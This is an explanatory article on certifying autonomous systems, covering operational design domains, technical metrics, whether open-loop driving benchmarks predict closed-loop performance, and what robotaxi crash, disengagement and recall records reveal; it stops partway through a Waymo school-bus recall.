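# Certifying autonomous systems: technical metrics and benchmarks built with operators

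## What a certificate claims and what a benchmark measures

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions toward a goal without continuous human control. Examples include driverless taxis, inspection drones, warehouse robots, some weapons, and software agents that carry out errands on a computer. Somebody usually has to approve such a system before it goes into service. The most formal kind of approval is certification, in which an authorised body, such as a transport regulator, an aviation authority or a military test office, finds that the system meets stated requirements for a stated use. Some bodies base this finding on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for that use. Others prefer task-based certification, in which they approve one task at a time, as with human trainees. Both approaches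 require evidence, much of which comes from tests.

Engineers define the "stated use" in a certificate through an operational design domain, meaning the places, conditions and times for which they designed the system. For a driverless taxi, this might be certain streets of one city, below a certain speed, and never in snow. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) reproduces the standard wording, which covers "environmental, geographical, and time-of-day restrictions" and any traffic or road features that must be present or absent. The term is used mainly for road vehicles, but *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) applies it to farm machines. Its procedure repeatedly compares the domain with scenarios (described sequences of events and conditions to which the system must respond) and removes conditions that exceed the machine's capabilities. A maker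 can therefore narrow the domain until the system passes, which is honest as long as the buyer knows which conditions were removed.

### Metrics and benchmarks

A technical metric is a number that testers compute from a system's outputs under set conditions. Two of the most common, recall and precision, apply to detectors. Recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds, and precision is the share of its alarms that are correct. Other metrics include trajectory error, the distance between a predicted path and the true one, and the rate of collisions in simulation.

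Hora de Carvalho (2024), in *Evaluating Front-end & Back-end of Human Automation Interaction Applications*, defines a benchmark as a set of tests together with the measurements made on them. A benchmark used for certification also needs a fixed procedure and a scoring rule so that results from different laboratories can be compared. Some benchmarks are open-loop, meaning that the system receives recorded data that its actions cannot change. In a closed-loop test, the system's actions affect what it encounters next, so a car that brakes late ends up too close to the vehicle in front. Either kind can have high or low predictive validity, which is how well the score predicts performance in real use.

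An operator-informed benchmark is one whose tasks, conditions, scoring or pass marks come from operators or from records of deployed systems. The term is descriptive rather than standardised, and a benchmark can be operator-informed to different degrees. For example, a set of simulated junctions invented by a designer becomes partly operator-informed once the designer uses near-miss reports from a fleet to choose which junctions to include. Most such benchmarks will still use technical metrics and produce numerical results, but operators help determine what the testers count and under which conditions.

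### Who counts as an operator

Here, "operator" always means a person who runs, supervises, assists or works beside the system, or who does the same job without it. These people work in different positions and know different things.

A supervisor watches one or more systems and can stop or redirect them. Supervisors know which behaviour looks wrong from outside and how alarms compete for their attention, but they see the world mostly through a screen that someone else designed. A remote assistant gives the system advice or permission but does not drive. The system typically calls on assistants when it is stuck, so they see many hard cases, but they learn much less about cases in which it was confidently wrong and did not ask for help. At a meeting on driverless vehicles at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), panellists named construction zones, encounters with police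 and rescue missions as examples of cases that vehicles must handle before mass deployment (Schlenoff, Lightman and colleagues, 2022, *Workshop Report*).

The person who does the job today, such as a taxi driver or a bridge inspector on a rope, knows the unwritten practice of the trade and can describe competent work. That person may not be able to say how a machine will fail, since machines may fail in ways that people do not. At the NIST workshop, Adam Campbell of Gatik, a company that runs driverless deliveries, proposed the human driver as the baseline for the vehicle, but conceded that the number and variety of drivers make a statistical comparison difficult.

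The last group is people who share the scene without controlling anything, such as a cyclist, or a firefighter who needs a driverless car to keep off a hose. They may never have heard of an operational design domain, but they see consequences that the system's own logs can miss, such as the minutes a fire crew lost. According to Schlenoff and colleagues, the panellists agreed that people inside and outside a vehicle affect its safety, and noted that no baseline exists for what to expect of them.

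### What changes when the operator leaves the controls

Testers of an ordinary machine can assume that a competent operator will make up for what the machine lacks. Middleton (2021) writes in *Best Practice for Effective Requirements and Measures for Autonomous Defense Systems* that without the operator's experience, the judgement and tactics needed to employ the system have to become part of the system itself. Someone then has to specify and test them.

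According to the US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025), removing a human operator removes an independent layer of protection and shifts responsibility for safety from the user to the designer, the developer and the tester. Operators spend years learning to avoid hazards, but much of what they learn is never written down, because people who write plans for human crews rely on them to infer the obvious. In the department's example, a team writes that a robot arm shall not contact objects and also that it shall grasp the tool. A person would infer that the tool is an exception, but for a machine the exception has to be specified. The department also notes that accidents kill several people every year even with highly trained crews.

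*Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020), a study from the Institute for Defense Analyses, points out that even a fully autonomous system has a human somewhere in its chain of decisions, if only to give the first order. A test of the machine alone therefore leaves out part of the system that will be in service.

### From a component score to a certificate

Getting from a test score to a certificate takes three inferences. The tester infers how the whole system behaves from a component's score, and then infers from that behaviour how well the system performs in use. The certifying body then generalises from that performance to every use within the stated domain.

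In a hypothetical example, a drone flies around steel road bridges without a pilot, photographs the steel and sends any picture that seems to show a crack to a human inspector. On a test set of 1,000 photographs with cracks and 1,000 without, its detector finds 950 of the cracks and raises 50 false alarms. Its recall is 950/1,000, or 95%, and its precision is 950/(950 + 50), also 95%.

**Component to system.** The detector can find cracks only in the pictures the drone takes. Under the deck, the drone loses its satellite signal and keeps further from the steel, so some pictures are blurred. If the drone gets usable pictures of 80% of the cracks, the system finds about 0.95 × 0.80 = 76% of them, with no known fault in the detector. The Department of Defense warns that integrated systems can fail despite "fully functioning" components. Delay, noise or poor calibration in one part can cause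 a serious problem in later parts.

Suppose a real bridge yields 2,000 usable photographs, ten of which show a crack. At the same error rates, the drone raises nine or ten correct alarms and about a hundred false ones (5% of 1,990). Precision falls from 95% to about 9% because cracks are rare on bridges and common in the test set. An inspector who has to dismiss ten false alarms for every true one may begin to dismiss true ones as well, leaving the bridge owner unaware of cracks the drone found.

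A certificate can cover conditions that were never tested. Suppose the maker follows the drone on forty bridges, inspectors check the steel by hand, and the results are good. All forty flights took place in summer, but the certificate covers any daylight flight below a set wind speed, including flights in January, when there is frost on the steel. A software update in the spring may then replace the detector that was tested, which is one reason for in-service monitoring, the collection and reporting of safety data after approval. Porter and colleagues consider the step from tested to untested conditions the first core challenge of the field, and they add that testers cannot make it with a system whose inner workings they cannot see. A separate, non-statistical problem is that the bridge owner may take the certificate to mean that the drone finds cracks, when the certifying body found only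 that it flies safely.

### Verification, validation and two kinds of testing

Engineers have names for two of the questions in this chain. Verification is the check that a system meets its specification. Validation is the check that it meets the need for which somebody ordered it, in the most realistic environment that testers can achieve. If the specification demanded 95% recall on those 2,000 test photographs, the drone passes verification. It may well fail validation in the inspector's office. (In machine learning the word has another meaning: a validation dataset is held-out data that developers use to tune a model, and good results on it do not show fitness for use.)

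Sometimes the specification is at fault. Middleton imagines an autonomous combat vehicle that must keep its assigned place in a formation for 95% of manoeuvres. No one could test this requirement, because it gives no distances or times. His replacement has the vehicle stay 400 to 800 metres to the side of the nearest friendly vehicle and 600 to 1,200 metres ahead or behind, and start moving within ten seconds of when that vehicle does. The percentage of time in position also doesn't show how far the vehicle strayed or why, so he would record over time the actual spacing, the spacing the vehicle perceived and its safety warnings. The reason matters because a vehicle that left its place to avoid a real obstacle may have been working as intended.

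Those recordings are measures of performance, which describe the system's own features. Middleton separates them from measures of effectiveness, which describe what the system achieves for the mission in its expected environment. For this vehicle, he compares its position with the best position for jamming enemy equipment. Measures of suitability, which include reliability and maintenance, describe whether people can keep the system running.

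Military practice also divides testing by purpose. Engineers and managers use developmental testing during design to see how far the system has come and what to fix. Operational testing is meant to establish whether the system is effective and suitable under the conditions of real use. For cybersecurity, the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.89, Test and Evaluation* (November 2020) requires operational tests with representative users and a representative environment, which may include maintainers, training and the help desk.

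The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers operational testing of systems with AI components. Testers may examine the AI model alone, but they must then examine it together with the rest of the system and with the human team. They also keep a test dataset that shares no examples with the developers' data and that the developers never see. The manual excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until test procedures for them mature, so it does not yet apply to software agents built on language models.

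### The general difficulties

In its 2025 guidebook, the Department of Defense lists two overarching challenges and thirteen specific difficulties. The first overarching challenge is to make testing continuous, from early research until after fielding, instead of a series of separate stages. The second is to test the whole cycle in which a system observes, orients itself, decides and acts, because an error in any step can disrupt the others.

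| Difficulty | What testers face |
|---|---|
| Requirements | Wanted behaviour is too broad, too narrow or untestable as written |
| Infrastructure | Ranges and tools date from conventional systems |
| Personnel | People trained in testing often lack experience of autonomy, and the reverse |
| Exploitable vulnerabilities | Adversaries can disrupt data links or fool learned components |
| Safety | Proof of safety means proof that hazards do not exist |
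| Ethics | Principles such as "equitable" have no established test |
| Data | Realistic data are scarce, hard to label and sometimes proprietary |
| Human-autonomy teaming | Existing measures do not capture how person and machine perform together |
| Black-box components | The reasons for a learned component's output are obscure |
| Mission evolution | Users find new uses that the original tests did not cover |
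| Dynamic learning | A system that learns in service drifts from the version tested |
| Test adequacy and coverage | Conditions combine into billions or trillions of cases |
| Integration and interoperability | Parts that work separately fail together, or beside other systems |

The department wrote the list for military systems that act physically, and some of the problems on it predate autonomous systems. The department says coverage is a problem for any system, but far worse without an operator who adjusts to conditions. An earlier example of mission evolution is the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb that engineers designed for fixed targets such as buildings and that crews learned to use against moving vehicles. Operators can help with mission evolution, requirements, teaming and the choice of which cases to cover, but they have little to offer on outdated test ranges or the inner workings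 of a neural network.

### Repeatability and relevance

Middleton lists both relevance and repeatability among the marks of a good measure, and much of the disagreement about certification is over what to do when a test cannot fully achieve both. Those who put repeatability first want a test that gives the same result whoever runs it, so that a regulator can compare two products, a maker can check each new version and an outsider can audit the result. Relying on expert judgement makes this harder, and the Department of Defense accepts that some human performance standards need expert interpretation, which may reduce consistency and objectivity. Those who put relevance first reply that a precise result is of little use if it measures the wrong thing, and the think tank CNAS (2025) cautions that technical measures may not correlate directly with operational performance. Panellists at the NIST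 workshop saw the same problem in how metrics are written, since some are too general to test and others too specific to apply everywhere.

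## Testing whether a technical metric predicts performance in use

CNAS cautions that technical measures may not correlate with operational performance. A tester can check this for each metric by scoring several systems on both the metric and operational performance, then calculating how closely the two sets of scores correlate. The result is an estimate of the metric's predictive validity. Nearly all the published examples concern driving software, because researchers in that field have large stores of recorded drives, as well as simulators in which a system can drive by itself.

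### Running the check

The tester first defines a countable outcome that the metric is meant to predict, such as the share of trips completed without a collision. "Safety" alone is too vague. The tester then scores several systems on both the metric and the outcome. The systems should differ in design, and some should be about as good as those that will apply for certification, because a metric can separate bad systems from good ones but still rank the good ones incorrectly.

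The usual summary is Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ. The tester ranks the n systems on each score, takes the difference d between each system's two ranks, and computes

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

A value of 1 means that both scores put the systems in the same order, and −1 means that the orders are opposite. Near 0, knowing one order is no help in guessing the other. (Ties need a small correction.)

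*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collects scores for eight driving systems on two benchmarks, a set small enough to work through by hand. In NAVSIM, which is open-loop, the system plans the next four seconds of driving from a recorded street scene. Software then checks the plan for collisions, near misses, leaving the road, discomfort and lack of progress, while other road users move as they did in the recording. In Bench2Drive, which is closed-loop, the system drives 220 short routes in CARLA, an open-source simulator. Its score on each route is the percentage completed, multiplied by a penalty for each infraction (0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, for example, and 0.7 for driving too slowly).

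| System | NAVSIM score (rank) | Bench2Drive score (rank) | d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 (1) | 83.02 (2) | 1 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 (2) | 89.15 (1) | 1 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 (3) | 66.77 (5) | 4 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 (4) | 76.15 (3) | 1 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 (5) | 73.86 (4) | 1 |
| WoTE | 88.3 (6) | 61.71 (6) | 0 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 (7) | 59.95 (7) | 0 |
| UniAD | 83.4 (8) | 45.81 (8) | 0 |

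The squared rank differences add up to 8, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 8)/(8 × 63) ≈ 0.90. The correlation is strong, but with only eight systems the approximate 95% interval is wide, from 0.55 to 0.98. Closed-loop scores also vary by about five points between runs of the same system, so VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt, which are 2.3 points apart, might swap ranks in a second run.

An older metric, displacement error (how far a system's trajectory is from the human driver's path), is a much worse predictor. If it predicted driving performance well, its correlation with the driving score would be close to −1. Wang and colleagues report a correlation of −0.36 across seven systems, but the scores in their paper give about −0.14. With so few systems, neither value differs reliably from zero.

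The last step is to look for cases where the metric and the outcome disagree. The clearest case in the table is SafeDrive, which scores best of all eight on NAVSIM for avoiding collisions, avoiding near misses and staying on the road, but drops from third to fifth in closed-loop driving. Wang and colleagues attribute this to caution. Bench2Drive penalises slow driving, unlike NAVSIM. They also correlated each part of the NAVSIM score with the driving score and got 0.83 for progress but only 0.45 for avoiding collisions.

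The eight systems' collision scores differed little, ranging from 97.8 to 99.5, and the outcome itself rewards progress, so this result does not show that progress matters more than collisions. A regulator concerned with injuries would have to repeat the exercise with injuries, or at least collisions, as the outcome.

The tester can do the same search within a single system by grouping cases by weather, type of road or kind of road user. It helps to name the groups beforehand, because a tester who divides the data in forty ways will find a group or two that looks bad by chance. The tester should test those groups again on new data.

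### Two earlier studies of driving software

In 2018, researchers commonly judged a driving network by how well it predicted an expert's steering. Codevilla, López and colleagues trained 45 networks to steer from camera images in the CARLA simulator and scored them in two ways (*On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, 2018). The open-loop score was the mean squared difference between the network's predicted steering angle and the expert's across the recorded images. For the closed-loop score, each network steered a car on 25 trips through a town and weather it had not seen in training.

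They excluded the half of the results with the worst open-loop error and, using the raw scores rather than ranks, computed Pearson's correlation, which measures how close the points lie to a straight line. Its strength was 0.39. Two of the networks had similar prediction errors but drove very differently. One crashed on every trip, typically because it turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction, while the other completed most of its trips. A single large error in a turn is enough to cause a crash but hardly changes the average error over thousands of images.

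*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) found that planners (the software that chooses a vehicle's path) with higher open-loop scores tended to have lower closed-loop scores. The study tested planners on 1,118 scenarios in nuPlan, a simulator built on 1,300 hours of recorded driving. The open-loop score reflects how closely a plan matches the next eight seconds of the human driver's path. The closed-loop score reflects collisions, progress, comfort and rule-keeping over 15 seconds of simulated driving. Both scores run from 0 to 100.

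A simple rule-based planner more than twenty years old follows the middle of its lane and keeps its distance. It scored 38 in the open-loop test and 77 in the closed-loop test with reacting traffic. A small network that received no information about other vehicles had the best open-loop score, 86, but scored only 54 in closed loop. Across the six planners that were not built to do well on both tests, the rank correlation between the two scores was about −0.8.

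Dauner and colleagues built the seventh planner, a hybrid, from a rule-based planner that scored 92 in closed loop and 42 in open loop. The simulator's controller uses only the first two seconds of any plan, so they added a learned correction to the part after that. The open-loop score doubled to 84, while the closed-loop score stayed at 92 because the car drove exactly as before. Adding this one planner to the other six weakens the rank correlation to roughly −0.4, which shows how much such a figure depends on which planners are in the sample.

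The closed-loop scores also have faults. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which presents the nuPlan benchmark, points out that the simulated traffic follows nearly the same rules as the old rule-based planner and may favour it. That planner still beat the best learned planner, by 76 to 73, when the other vehicles replayed their recorded movements, so the traffic model can't fully explain its lead. A more serious problem is that the planner that scored 92 chooses among candidate paths using a function much like nuPlan's scoring rule, so some of its lead may reflect a good fit to the test.

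### Averages that hide a critical group

Two hypothetical pedestrian detectors, A and B, are tested on 1,000 pedestrians, including 40 who are directing traffic, such as police officers or road workers with stop signs. Each detector finds 980 people, a recall of 98%. All 20 people A misses are directing traffic, while B's misses are spread roughly evenly across all the pedestrians.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
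|---|---|---|
| All pedestrians | 980 of 1,000 (98%) | 980 of 1,000 (98%) |
| People directing traffic | 20 of 40 (50%) | 39 of 40 (97.5%) |
| Everyone else | 960 of 960 (100%) | 941 of 960 (98%) |

The people A misses stand in the road on purpose and expect drivers to obey them. The two detectors have equal overall recall, and if the test set had 4 such people instead of 40, A would miss two of them and its overall recall would rise to 99.8%. A tester therefore has to know that the group matters and collect enough examples of it. Forty cases are enough to tell A from B, but they only narrow A's recall in the group to between about 35% and 65%.

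The same pattern appears in real data, in a milder form. Codevilla and colleagues used videos from real cars to score three existing networks that choose between accelerating, braking and turning left or right. Overall accuracy ranged from 78.0% to 83.3%, but accuracy in turns ranged from 32.4% to 50.7%. A buyer who saw only the overall figures would not know that even the best network was wrong in about half of all turns.

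*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares the ranks of six published driving systems on two open-loop leaderboards with their behaviour in scenes where a pedestrian stands near the car's path. No rank correlation, positive or negative, was stronger than 0.43. Six systems are too few to rule out a moderate relation, so the second part of the study is stronger evidence.

The researchers erased the pedestrian from the photograph and asked each system for a new plan. If the pedestrian had influenced the driving, the two plans should differ. They used 246 scenes from Singapore, at the recorded speed and at two set speeds. In 787 cases, the plan made without the pedestrian would have come within a metre of where that person was about to be. In 15 of those cases (1.9%), putting the pedestrian back moved the plan by at least half a metre and added at least half a metre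 of clearance.

This is itself an open-loop test, so a system that would have braked a moment later gets no credit. But it explains how leaderboard scores can be misleading. A system that always plans to travel only a short distance rarely comes near anyone, so it can score as well as one that detects the pedestrian and yields. One of the six systems planned about half the distance the human driver covered.

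Closed-loop tests can also average over critical cases. *LaWanle* (2026) observes that closed-loop benchmarks in scenes reconstructed from real drives mainly report totals over whole routes. It cites an earlier test, modelled on the European car-safety programme Euro NCAP, in which the car meets a stopped, oncoming or crossing vehicle. Two well-known systems often crashed in that test: UniAD collided in 89% of runs and VAD in 93%. Both had among the lowest displacement errors of the seven systems that Wang and colleagues compared.

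### Open-loop tests and compounding error

In an open-loop test, a mistake doesn't affect the images the system receives next. On the road, a mistake changes the car's position, and the system then receives images unlike those in its training data, which makes another mistake more likely.

*Robots That Take Initiative* (2026), a paper on robots that assist people, gives a simple model of this. The chance of an error starts at ε₀ per step and rises by a fixed amount k with each error, so after (1 − ε₀)/k errors the robot gets every step wrong. If ε₀ is 2% and k is 5 percentage points, a test on recorded data would predict 0.02 × 40 = 0.8 errors over 40 steps. With the errors feeding back, the expected number is about 2.4, and the gap widens as the task gets longer. The paper adds that people change their goals in response to what the robot does, which a recording cannot reproduce.

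In an example from Wang and colleagues, a driving planner that is slightly slow for four seconds loses perhaps 2% of its progress score in NAVSIM. Over a full route, the same slowness can make the car miss a green light, wait through the red, collect penalties for driving slowly and run out of time. The researchers offer this as a likely mechanism, since their data show only correlations.

Recorded traffic also does not react. A car that cuts in sharply may look safe because the vehicle behind keeps to its recorded path, whereas a real driver might brake or swerve. This may explain an odd result in *iPad* (2025), which compared 20 saved versions of one planner. Versions with better open-loop collision scores tended to drive worse in closed loop, while those with better progress scores tended to drive better. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, adds that open-loop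 metrics often penalise a good manoeuvre because the human driver chose another.

When the two scores disagree, the closed-loop score isn't always more reliable, because it also depends on the simulator's physics, the car's controller and chance, according to the same survey. *Model-Based Policy Adaptation for Closed-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) distinguishes two sources of a poor result. The simulated images may differ from those the system was trained on, which is partly due to the simulator, or the system may have learned to copy human paths without any feedback on where its own would lead.

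*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test that lies between the two kinds. The system first plans four seconds of driving from a real recorded scene. It then plans again from each of a set of pre-rendered images, which show the view from places where the car might be after those four seconds, some a little to one side, some further ahead or behind. The plans that start nearest to where the first plan ended count most. The test therefore checks whether a system can recover after drifting off course, but because the images are made in advance, it needs no running simulator and only about a sixth as many interactions as a full simulation.

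They compared the result with closed-loop driving in nuPlan for 37 rule-based and 46 learned planners. Pearson's correlation was 0.89, against 0.83 when they scored only one plan per scene. Displacement error was almost unrelated to closed-loop performance. Both correlations make the method look somewhat better than it is. The 83 planners are variants of a handful of designs, and they received the true positions of everything around them, so the comparison did not test whether the rendered images are good enough for a system that relies on cameras.

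### Components tested apart from the system

The drone's detector scored 95%, but the drone found only 76% of the cracks because the rest of the system gave the detector poor pictures. Driving research includes similar cases and some opposite ones.

Dauner and colleagues' planners also had perfect information about their surroundings, so even their closed-loop scores measure only one component of a driving system. As a reference, they gave the simulator the path the human driver had taken. That path scores 100 in the open-loop test by definition, but in closed loop it scored 80 when traffic reacted and 94 when it did not, partly because the controller sometimes drifted from the path.

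*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) recorded both what several systems detected and what they did. Where other vehicles completely blocked the road, the system TransFuser++ correctly detected a vehicle ahead but planned to continue at full speed and hit it. A detection metric would have counted this as a success. In other scenes, where cars were parked at unusual angles, TransFuser++ got the angle wrong but sometimes still steered around the car. In those cases, a metric for the estimated angle would have counted a harmless error.

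In both cases, the score was a valid measure of the component. To use it as evidence about the system, a tester needs records from runs of the whole system that show both what the component produced and what happened next.

### Scenarios already seen in training

CARLA has a limited set of scenarios, and developers commonly train and test their systems on the same ones. A system may then pass because it recognises the scenario. Gerstenecker and colleagues designed the Fail2Drive benchmark to measure how much of a score depends on such recognition.

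The benchmark consists of 100 pairs of short routes. One route in each pair contains a standard CARLA scenario, and the other keeps the same road, traffic and destination but changes one feature. For example, an animal crosses the road instead of a pedestrian, or vehicles block both lanes. Any difference in results between the two routes should come from that change. Seven learned driving systems drove the routes under three different random settings.

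Their success rate, the share of routes they finished without an infraction, fell by an average of 22.8% on the changed routes. This is a relative drop, measured as a percentage of each system's success rate on familiar routes, according to the formula in *BLUE* (2026), which uses the same benchmark. The seven drops range from 11.5% to 31.8%. In absolute terms, the mean success rate fell from about 63% to about 48%, or 15 percentage points. The changed routes were passable, since a hand-written program with access to the simulator's true state succeeded on 95.3% of them.

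The order of the systems also changed. PlanT 2.0, which receives the exact position of every object, led on familiar routes with 85.0% success but fell to 58.0% on unfamiliar ones. TransFuser++ fell from 78.5% to 61.1% and took first place. The rank correlation between success on familiar and unfamiliar routes is 0.82 across all seven systems and exactly zero across the four best. Four systems prove little, but a certifying body mostly sees applicants from the top of the range, where a correlation computed over good and bad systems together may be of no help.

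Gerstenecker and colleagues also found signs that each system had learned to change lanes at a particular cue, regardless of whether the lane was free, instead of learning the general rule. At a construction site, PlanT 2.0's score fell from perfect to zero when the researchers removed the traffic cones and left the large warning sign. TransFuser++'s score fell to zero when they removed the sign.

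For the four best systems, a score that combines driving quality and success fell by 53.6% where the change called for unusual behaviour, such as stopping and waiting at a blocked road, but by 7.2% where only the look of something ahead had changed. The tests were run in a simulator, and Gerstenecker and colleagues do not claim that the figures carry over to real roads. Their results do show that a high score on familiar scenarios is weak evidence of how a system will perform in unfamiliar ones.

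### Conditions absent from the test

A metric gives no information about conditions that never occur in the test, and a high score can make this gap hard to notice. Dauner and colleagues report that their planner, which scored 92 in nuPlan, never changes lanes because attempts to do so often ended in collisions and heavy penalties. It still won the benchmark's 2023 competition, so the benchmark's scores cannot have depended much on lane changes, which most drivers make every day.

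Whether a metric predicts well also depends on the conditions in which it was tested. Yang and colleagues diagnosed their six systems on pictures from one city, then on pictures from another where traffic drives on the other side of the road. The ranking of the systems held for some properties, including how far ahead they planned, but the exact values changed, as did the findings on how strongly each system responded to a hazard. In a separate test, they darkened and tinted the pictures to resemble night, which should not alter a correct plan. The pedestrian changed the plan more than the lighting did in only 4–23% of scenes.

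As a precaution, the certifying body can list the conditions in the operational design domain and mark which ones the test includes. The score provides no evidence about performance in the others, so the body must get that evidence elsewhere or exclude those conditions from the certification.

### What technical metrics are good for

Technical metrics are still worth keeping because they are often the only way to locate a fault. When TransFuser++ hit an unfamiliar obstacle, the object was clear in the laser data but the detector had drawn no box around it, which suggests a fault in the detector. On the blocked road, the detector had drawn the box but the plan did not account for it, which suggests a fault in the planner. A success rate records both events as collisions, so an engineer cannot use it to tell which component to repair.

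Open-loop tests also suit regression testing, in which a maker checks that a new version can still do what the old one could. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, calls open-loop tests inexpensive and reproducible, but treats their scores as auxiliary indicators, not final evidence of driving quality. Bench2Drive takes hours per system, and its scores vary by about five points from run to run, so a single run could easily miss a two-point decline. An open-loop test on the same recorded scenes gives nearly identical results each time, and the maker can see which scenes' results changed between versions.

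Evidence indicates that technical metrics predict driving performance much better when researchers choose the metric and the data with that performance in mind. Codevilla and colleagues raised their correlation from 0.39 to 0.54 by adding recordings in which the car recovers from disturbances, and to 0.77 by adding views from side cameras, without changing the error measure. They also tested a different measure, the share of predictions that were wrong by more than a set fraction of the correct angle. The network that scored best on this measure also drove best in 10 of 12 comparisons, against 6 of 12 for mean squared error. *NAVSIM* (2024) reports that its benchmark's score tracked closed-loop driving better than nuPlan's open-loop score did. The correlations of about 0.9 in the studies by Wang and by Cao and colleagues are consistent with this.

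Such results hold for the kind of system tested. Wang and colleagues cite work by Waymo, the driverless taxi company, that found a regular mathematical relation between open-loop error and closed-loop failures within one family of designs, but not across families. A maker can therefore rely on a validated metric to assess the next version of its own product with more confidence than a regulator can use it to compare two makers. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* recommends at least one test on real recordings and one closed-loop test in which traffic reacts, which seems a sensible minimum for both makers and regulators.

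All of these correlation studies measure performance in simulated driving. In 2018, Codevilla and colleagues expected the weak link between prediction error and driving quality to hold in the real world too, but they were unsure of the details and called for a similar study with physical vehicles. The later studies still use simulators. A regulator who accepts a metric because ρ is 0.90 is therefore also relying on the simulator, and someone has to check separately that the simulator's results match real runs and incidents.

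## Finding failure modes in records from deployed systems

Testers can search records of real runs and incidents for failures that nobody thought to simulate. People usually write these records for other purposes, such as dispatching an ambulance or satisfying a regulator. Before counting anything, testers should find out who wrote each record, what prompted it, and what the writer didn't have time or didn't want to include. The fullest public examples come from robotaxis, the driverless taxis operating in several American cities.

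| Record | Who writes it | What triggers an entry | What is missing | How the writer can shape it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash report | The company | A collision | Harm without contact, such as a blocked ambulance | Chooses the wording and the video extract |
| Disengagement report | The company, from test drives | A test driver or the system ends automated driving | Commercial service | Decides which interventions count and where to test |
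| Remote-assistance log | The company | The vehicle asks for help | Cases in which the vehicle was wrong and did not ask | Sets the threshold for asking and can keep the log secret |
| Recall report | The company | A decision that a safety defect exists | Similar events with another cause | Defines the defect, and so which events belong to it |
| Complaint | Dispatchers, fire crews, bus drivers, residents | Somebody notices and has time to report | Events at night or on very busy days, and the cause inside the vehicle | May report more when a dispute with the company is under way |

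### Crash reports and the Cruise collision

In the United States, companies must report crashes of automated vehicles to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). They reported 927 crashes in the year to June 2026, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a paper for a legislative hearing. The reports since 2021 include two deaths and 218 crashes with injuries, seven of them serious.

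California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) used to require crash reports only for vehicles on a testing permit. Its rules of 28 April 2026 also require them for vehicles in commercial service, and companies must keep reporting in the federal format even if the federal government stops requiring reports.

Crash reports are most useful for finding failure modes when a fault leads directly to an impact. In October 2021, a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign in California. Its software had wrongly flagged a tiny rounding difference as an error in the car's position and shut itself down, and the car crashed within 2.5 seconds. Detection and planning scores don't measure whether a system will shut itself down in traffic.

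Patterns across many reports can also reveal a fault. The Assembly's paper cites research finding that 58% of the automated-vehicle crashes reported in California from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions. NHTSA opened an investigation after complaints that cars from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, braked hard for no good reason, and closed it in 2024 after a software recall. The driver behind is often blamed for a rear-end collision, so a tester who kept only the crashes that were the robotaxi's fault could have discarded evidence of the hard braking.

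In Cruise's most serious crash, on 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian, who landed in the path of a Cruise car. The car hit the pedestrian and stopped, then moved off again and dragged the person 20 feet (6 metres). The DMV withdrew Cruise's permit after claims that the company had paused its video of the crash before the dragging began. Cruise never regained permission to run cars without a human driver.

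A simulated collision rate would not have revealed this failure, because it counts one collision whether the car then stays still or drives on. A tester might even have excluded the case, since another driver caused it. A test that starts at the impact would have shown the fault. In that test, a second vehicle knocks a dummy into the car's path, and the testers record whether the car stays where it is until a person has checked underneath. A certifying body should also ask for the whole recording of a crash, including the minutes after the first stop, which is when this failure occurred.

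### Disengagement reports and their replacement

A disengagement happens when a test driver or the system ends automated driving. California's 2018 rules required companies to report their disengagements every year, with the causes and the miles driven. The requirement applied only to vehicles on a testing permit, so the cars that carried paying passengers were exempt.

Commentators often ranked companies by miles driven per disengagement. A company can improve that ratio by testing on easy streets. It can also tell its drivers to wait longer before they intervene, which makes testing more dangerous. Official descriptions of the reporting rule also differ. The Assembly's paper describes a disengagement as a response to a failure or a safety need, whereas the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* describes a duty to report any deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones.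 Two companies that read the rule differently would have reported very different numbers for the same driving.

The DMV dropped the reports in April 2026 because, in its view, they "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies now report system failures, immobilised vehicles and total miles. Those on a testing permit also report hard braking, but only on roads with a limit of 35 mph or more, so the data leave out sudden braking on slower city streets. Hard braking means slowing at more than 5 m/s² for at least half a second and losing at least 3 m/s of speed.

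The new system failure category also has a gap. The DMV defines a system failure as a malfunction or degradation that prevents the software from driving reliably, so a test driver who takes over because working software has misread a situation may have nothing to report, even though such misreadings are the most important cases to include in a benchmark.

### Recalls and the stopped school buses

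In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, and stay stopped until the children are clear. In autumn 2025, Waymo's robotaxis began driving past such buses. Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filled in for NHTSA.

Waymo's software already had a feature that kept the car from obstructing priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. With the new predictions, a car that had slowed or stopped for a school bus could classify itself as an obstruction and drive on. Neither the feature nor the new prediction method had caused this before the release combined them.

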